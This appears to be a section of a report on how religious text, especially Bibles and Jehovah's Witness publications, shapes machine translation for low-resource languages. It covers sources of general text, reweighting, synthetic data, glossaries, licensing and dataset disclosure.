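If a church team has translated the Gospels and Acts into its own language and wants drafts of the New Testament letters, religious text is the right training data, and more of it helps. In *The eBible Corpus*, a model for Yopno, a language of Papua New Guinea, scored between 6.5 and 8.4 BLEU on five of the letters after training only on Mark, and between 15.0 and 20.5 after training on all four Gospels and Acts.

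The team's own translation already reflects its religion, but text from another denomination may not. A Bible in a related language could supply useful examples but also introduce terms that the church rejects, such as the Witnesses' phrase for the cross. It also may not help, since the effect of adding a related language on scores for the letters ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 10.6. Secular text would probably add little to the drafts, but ordinary writing by speakers could help the team judge whether the drafts sound natural.

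The church can agree to the use of its own translation, but the related Bible needs separate permission. An outside team planning the first Bible for a mostly non-Christian community would have to consult far more people. The conflict in Zoquipan shows why the agreement of a few Christian speakers might not be enough.

The main danger is that reviewers will miss a mistranslated verse and readers may accept the printed error as scripture. *The eBible Corpus* therefore calls for effective ways to keep a human translator in the process. It suggests showing the model's confidence beside each draft to help the translator decide where to concentrate. Long, complex verses tend to score worse, and the New Testament letters contain many of them. A translator should still check every verse, because the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

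With that review in place, the decision is much easier for a drafting tool than for the clinic. But the team should keep the model for its own work, because if someone released it as a general translator, people might use it for medical advice that no reviewer had checked.

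## Reducing the influence of religious text on a model

A builder who uses religious text, or starts from a model already trained on it, can still limit its effect. The best first step is usually to add text on other subjects, because this supplies missing vocabulary without removing any training text. In Guinea-Bissau Creole, for example, adding 300 dictionary sentences nearly doubled the score on everyday text. Removing or reweighting religious text can make a system worse, so it makes sense to try that later.

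### News, government and community text

Palen-Michel and colleagues built Multilingual Open Text, a collection of 2.8 million news articles in 44 languages, from the websites of Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government. They filtered out news agency stories to leave only public domain text. In 13 of the languages, the corpus has more text than Wikipedia. For Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, it has 7.6 million characters, compared with Wikipedia's 150,000. But it has only 1,744 articles in Lingala and one in Bambara, not counting captions and short descriptions.

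The articles have their own bias, because an American broadcaster chooses which countries and events to cover. Palen-Michel and colleagues expect the corpus to be about as biased as other news, and they point out that a 1994 law forbids US officials to interfere in the reporting.

The articles are almost all untranslated. A language model can train on them directly, and a translation system can use them too. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* had a system turn each sentence into a list of numbers and rebuild the sentence from it, to train it to write the language. Scores improved in 105 of the 114 languages tested this way, and the average gain was 5.2 chrF++ points. The sentences came from crawled web pages, which in small languages may be largely religious.

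Governments publish translated text. In *Preparing the Vuk'uzenzele and ZA-gov-multilingual South African multilingual corpora*, Lastrucci, Dzingirai and colleagues (2023) aligned 162 cabinet statements and 53 issues of a government magazine in South Africa's 11 official languages. The statements yielded up to 19,000 sentence pairs per language pair, and the magazine about 2,200. They trained an existing translation model further on the cabinet statements, and it scored 35.4 BLEU from Xitsonga into English but only 8.0 from isiNdebele into English. The test sentences came from the same statements, so even the higher score is weak evidence of how well the model would translate ordinary conversation. Lastrucci and colleagues warn that models trained on this text may overlook parts of society and reflect the dominant politics.

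A corpus described as mixed may contain more religious text than a builder expects. *WebCrawl African* (Vegi, J et al., 2022) describes a corpus of 695,000 sentence pairs from four websites. One belongs to the South African government and one publishes short stories, but the other two answer spiritual questions and print gospel lyrics. Swahili and Yorùbá are not official languages of South Africa, so the 64,500 Swahili–English pairs and 6,300 Yorùbá–English pairs probably come largely from the religious sites. Someone who added these pairs to reduce the Bible's share of the training data could end up with more religious text.

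Vegi and colleagues added a filtered part of this corpus to a much larger training set for translation into English. BLEU rose in 12 of the corpus's 15 African languages, with the largest gain in siSwati (1.7 points), but fell by 2.6 points in Xitsonga. Scores also moved by up to 0.4 points in languages that received no new text, so many of the smaller gains could be chance.

Each of these sources has a narrow range, so it helps to combine several. However, a builder could not publish WebCrawl African and the South African corpora as one dataset, because their licences conflict. Community projects such as Kencorpus could fill some gaps, since speakers can write about things that neither a ministry nor a broadcaster covers. For a clinic, *OpenWHO* (2025) offers parallel health text, with 1,086 sentences in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, and 224 in Somali, which is very little for training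 but enough for a useful test.

### Professionally translated sentences

If little suitable text exists, a builder can pay for translations. *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes professional translations into 115 languages. One part consists of 863 English sentences containing about 5,500 common words. A program repeatedly picked the sentence with the highest share of words not yet covered, and a researcher edited the choices. In an earlier trial, sentences picked this way gave a chrF score of 31.7, compared with 30.5 for sentences picked at random. The other part consists of short documents that a language model wrote in English on a wide range of topics, with up to 584 translated into each language.

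Caswell and colleagues trained Gemini 2.0 Flash further on both parts. Its average chrF score for translation from English into the languages that have the 863 sentences rose from 35.6 to 38.9. They had no independent way to check the fluency of the translations in every language. Three reviewers marked factual errors in some of the documents. These errors matter little for translation, but anyone training a chatbot should filter them out first.

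Meta's MeDLEy collection has about 2,200 sentences in 109 languages, 92 of which are in neither SMOL nor an older set of the same kind. Linguists wrote the paragraphs in five languages, including Mandarin and Spanish. They covered dialogue, stories and instructions, and deliberately included 61 grammatical features, such as conditions and ways of showing respect. Translators could work from whichever of eight widely spoken languages they knew best.

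*Omnilingual MT* compares the two collections in Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yorùbá and Ganda. The table shows average chrF++ scores on a general test for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (internal settings).

| Added training text | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| MeDLEy | 22.3 | 23.2 |
| SMOL documents | 25.1 | 23.1 |
| MeDLEy and all of SMOL | 28.1 | 29.0 |

The gains were much smaller for NLLB-200, a translation model that already covered these languages. Its score for translating from English rose from 31.8 to 34.7 with all the data added and fell slightly with MeDLEy alone. New translations therefore help most when a model starts out weak in the language, though even the best Llama score in the table is low.

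### Removing duplicate Bibles

Ordinary deduplication software misses independent translations of the same book, but a program can easily match them by verse number and keep one version of each verse. Speakers should choose which translation to keep, since the newest may sound the most natural but a church may prefer an older one. Removing the others reduces variety, because two translations of a verse may show two ways to say the same thing.

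The same Bible verse can appear many times in the training data. *Omnilingual MT* lists about 600 million Bible sentences for some 1,600 languages, an average of 375,000 per language. A complete Bible has about 31,000 verses, so the average verse appears at least 12 times per language, probably because the researchers paired it with several languages and versions.

Caswell and colleagues trained a model to translate from all their languages into English. Every language had the same English sentences, so the model saw each one about 115 times per pass through the data. It memorised these repeated sentences and got worse at translating in every language pair. Bible text has the same structure when many translations are paired with one English version. Their result doesn't show how much harm two or three versions in a single language would do. To find out, a builder can train once with every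 version and once with only one, then compare the scores on general text.

### Limiting and reweighting religious text

The next option is to cap the amount of religious text. Results in *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* suggest how much a cap would reduce translation quality. The table gives BLEU scores on Wikipedia sentences translated into English by a model trained on different amounts of JW300.

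| Sentence pairs from JW300 | Afrikaans | Xhosa | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32.4 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| 50,000 | 40.9 | 16.2 | 7.8 |
| 100,000 | 42.0 | 19.9 | 7.9 |
| All (472,000 to 1,104,000) | 43.9 | 22.8 | 7.9 |

Capping the corpus at 50,000 pairs would have removed nearly nine-tenths of the Yorùbá data and barely lowered the score on this test. The same cap would have lowered the Xhosa score by 6.6 points. These figures measure only quality, so they don't show whether a capped system would use fewer religious terms.

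Reweighting keeps all the text but makes the system see general sentences more often. If there are *r* religious sentences and *g* general ones, and the builder wants general text to make up a share *s* of training, each general sentence must appear

*w* = *s* × *r* / ((1 − *s*) × *g*)

times as often as a religious one. With a Bible of 31,000 verses and 2,000 general sentences (an invented figure), an equal split requires a weight of 15.5. That is probably too high. In Guinea-Bissau Creole, repeating the general sentences five times helped, but ten repetitions gave a lower score than five. Five repetitions here would make general text about a quarter of the total. To reach half, the builder would also have to cut the Bible to 10,000 verses, perhaps keeping the shorter ones, since shorter religious sentences gave better everyday scores in Creole.

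Correcting a single term may take a much larger weight, like the 19-fold one in the deity's name example. Dealing with terms separately is usually easier.

Removing religious text does the most harm in languages that have little other text. The Meta researchers noticed a clear change in translation quality at about 40,000 sentence pairs, roughly a Bible plus one other source. Of the 1,561 language varieties in their Bible test, 1,289 had between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs, and many of these would have almost no parallel text without the Bible. Replacing religious text with web pages does not always help either. In Yorùbá, the same amount of crawled text gave a lower score than JW300.

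### Synthetic text can bring the wording back

When too little text remains, builders often use a translation system to produce more. In back-translation, the system translates text such as a Mossi web page into English, and builders train a new system on the resulting pairs to translate English into Mossi. Because people wrote the Mossi text, the new system still learns to produce Mossi from human writing. The first system's mistakes are in the English, which the new system uses only as input.

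The risk is greater in the opposite direction, when a system trained on scripture translates English articles into Mossi, because its religious vocabulary ends up in the text from which the next system learns to produce Mossi. Back-translated pairs pose the same risk if someone uses them to train a system that translates into English. For example, a Yorùbá page about Èṣù might become an English page about Satan, adding another example of the disputed translation.

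The Meta researchers made synthetic text by translating in both directions, and one of their two translation models was trained on Bible text in more than 1,700 languages. The researchers also used the Bible to filter out sentences, both when checking the language and when measuring whether two sentences matched in meaning. These filters could plausibly favour sentences that resemble scripture, but they did not test for this.

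They did test how much synthetic text to use. For the languages with the least data, average chrF++ scores on general text were:

| Synthetic share of training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 38.2 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| 20% | 21.1 | 41.1 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| 75% | 21.2 | 39.9 |

A modest share helped, and the researchers recommend 10% to 20% for these languages. But a system's overall score could rise by a point or two even if it still misnames a deity.

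In the Guarani Mbya experiment, two of 300 translations of everyday sentences into English contained the name Jesus where it didn't belong. At that rate, 100,000 synthetic sentences would include about 670 such errors, though with only two cases to go on, the number could be below 100 or above 2,000. The rate may also differ for translation from English into Guarani Mbya.

Before training on synthetic text, a builder can test whether the translation system adds religious wording by having it translate a few thousand non-religious sentences. A program can then search the output for biblical names and the marker words found in the audit, and a speaker of the language can read a sample for subtler cases. If religious wording appears often, human-written text or a different translation system is safer.

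### Domain labels and a final round of training

A domain label is a word placed before each training sentence, such as "scripture" or "conversation". The model learns which style goes with which label, and a user who wants everyday language can then ask for "conversation". The Meta team did something similar with languages, putting the name of the language before each untranslated document so that the model would associate the two.

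Labeling documents takes little work after an audit has sorted them, but the results depend on the examples each label covers. If all the text labeled general comes from cabinet statements, a request for general style may produce text that reads like a cabinet statement. Labels also can't supply words that are missing from the data. To check that the labels work, a builder can translate the same 200 everyday sentences under each label and have speakers judge the results blind. If the translations hardly differ, the labels probably have little effect.

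Another option is to finish training on a small set of general text. Each round of training adjusts the model's settings, so the final examples strongly influence its style and can weaken what it learned earlier. In the Guarani Mbya study, training on everyday text after the Bible gave the same score on everyday text as mixing the two, but a much lower score on the Bible. The lower Bible score would matter to a church using the model, though it may not matter to a clinic.

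The last stages of training in *Omnilingual MT* included a round on SMOL, MeDLEy and a larger set of instructions and answers. The researchers scored the results with xCOMET, which estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For translation from English, the average score fell from 0.621 to 0.611 on one general test and rose from 0.523 to 0.539 on another. The largest gain, from 0.609 to 0.656, was on the Bible. The general text may have made the model better at writing these languages overall, but the scores are poor evidence that it made the model's style less biblical.

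Someone who can't retrain a commercial chatbot can put example translations in the request instead. Caswell and colleagues had a program choose ten SMOL examples that shared words with each sentence to be translated. This raised Gemini's score from 35.6 to 37.7, about two-thirds of the gain from training it further. The examples should come from a collection without scripture, or the program may choose verses. The collection also needs to be fairly large. When the Meta team tried a similar method on their own model, the average gain was 2.3 chrF++ points where they had at least 30,000 examples and 0.5 where they had fewer.

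### Correcting terms with a glossary

General text may never mention a disputed deity, so some terms need direct correction through a glossary of approved translations. Speakers of several faiths can draw it up from the 30 to 50 terms in the term check. Each entry should include example sentences that show when the translation applies, since the right English for *Èṣù* differs between a shrine and a sermon.

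One way to use a glossary is to add its entries to the training text. Caswell and colleagues added GATITOS, a list of about 4,000 English words and short phrases with translations, to their other data. The average chrF score rose only from 38.9 to 39.4. But GATITOS is a general word list that wasn't designed to correct religious terms, so this result doesn't show whether a reviewed glossary would work. A single entry for *Èṣù* would probably have little effect against hundreds of verses.

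Supplying the relevant entries and an example sentence with each request is often better. This works with systems that the builder can't retrain, and unlike a correction made inside the system, it survives when the company replaces the model. The new model may still ignore an entry, but repeating the term check would show this.

### Fair terms for new text

Speakers who write or translate new text may not want a large company to profit from it without giving anything back. Standard open licences offer the same terms to a university in Kenya and to a technology giant. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) illustrates this problem with a fictional story based on conversations with African researchers. In the story, a group creates a dataset in 20 African languages, and the group's funder releases it with no restrictions.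 A global company then uses the data to build a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford.

In 2024, Okorie, Omino and other researchers developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). It lets people in or from Africa and other developing countries use a dataset if they share any adapted version under the same licence. Everyone else must also provide a benefit that the community asks for, such as money, access to computers or a role in the project.

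The first group may make commercial use of the data only outside Africa and the developing world. This protects communities from having to pay for products built from their own language data, but it could also hurt local businesses. One of the researchers in the story runs a start-up in South Africa. Under NOODL, she couldn't sell people there a translator built from the data, even at a low price. A community that wants local companies to use its text would need to agree on separate terms with them.

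The requirement to share under the same licence can also make it hard to publish NOODL text with other data. For example, the South African government corpora require a different licence for adaptations. NOODL also could not have kept JW300 available, because the Witnesses owned its text.

### What a dataset or model description should disclose

Descriptions of recent systems can leave out religious text that was used to train an earlier model they were built from. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which describes a model that represents the meaning of sentences in many languages, lists 100 million examples in 700 languages from a source labelled "JW", almost certainly the Witnesses' publications. Meta built one of its Omnilingual MT translation systems from that model. *Omnilingual MT* doesn't include any Witness text among the main sources it describes, so someone auditing the translator would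 have to read both papers. The researchers acknowledge that their account of the data is incomplete.

Vegi and colleagues are more open about WebCrawl African. They answered a standard list of questions about their corpus, named all four websites and explained the terms of use. They also admitted that they didn't know the African languages and hadn't checked the text for bias. But their answers don't include the religious share of the text for each language, which someone building a Swahili model would most need to know.

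A useful description could fit on one page. The entries below are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Share by religious body | Bible text 52% of tokens, Watchtower text 6%, other religious text 3% |
| Translations used | One New Testament, published in 2012; two older versions removed |
| Permission | Written consent from the Bible publisher; none from the Witnesses, whose text came from a web crawl |
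| Consultation | Christian and Muslim speakers agreed; followers of the traditional religion have not been asked |
| Weighting | Each general sentence used five times |
| Synthetic text | 15% of tokens, from a translator trained mostly on scripture |
| Earlier models | Built from a multilingual model whose religious share is unknown |
| Tests | General and religious translation scored separately; 40 terms checked by speakers; chatbot answers about religion not tested |

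Developers should report the share of religious text for each language, because an average over 100 languages would hide those with nothing but a Bible. They should also list the tests that nobody ran. Otherwise a clinic might take a good translation score as evidence that the model is safe to answer patients' questions about blood transfusions.
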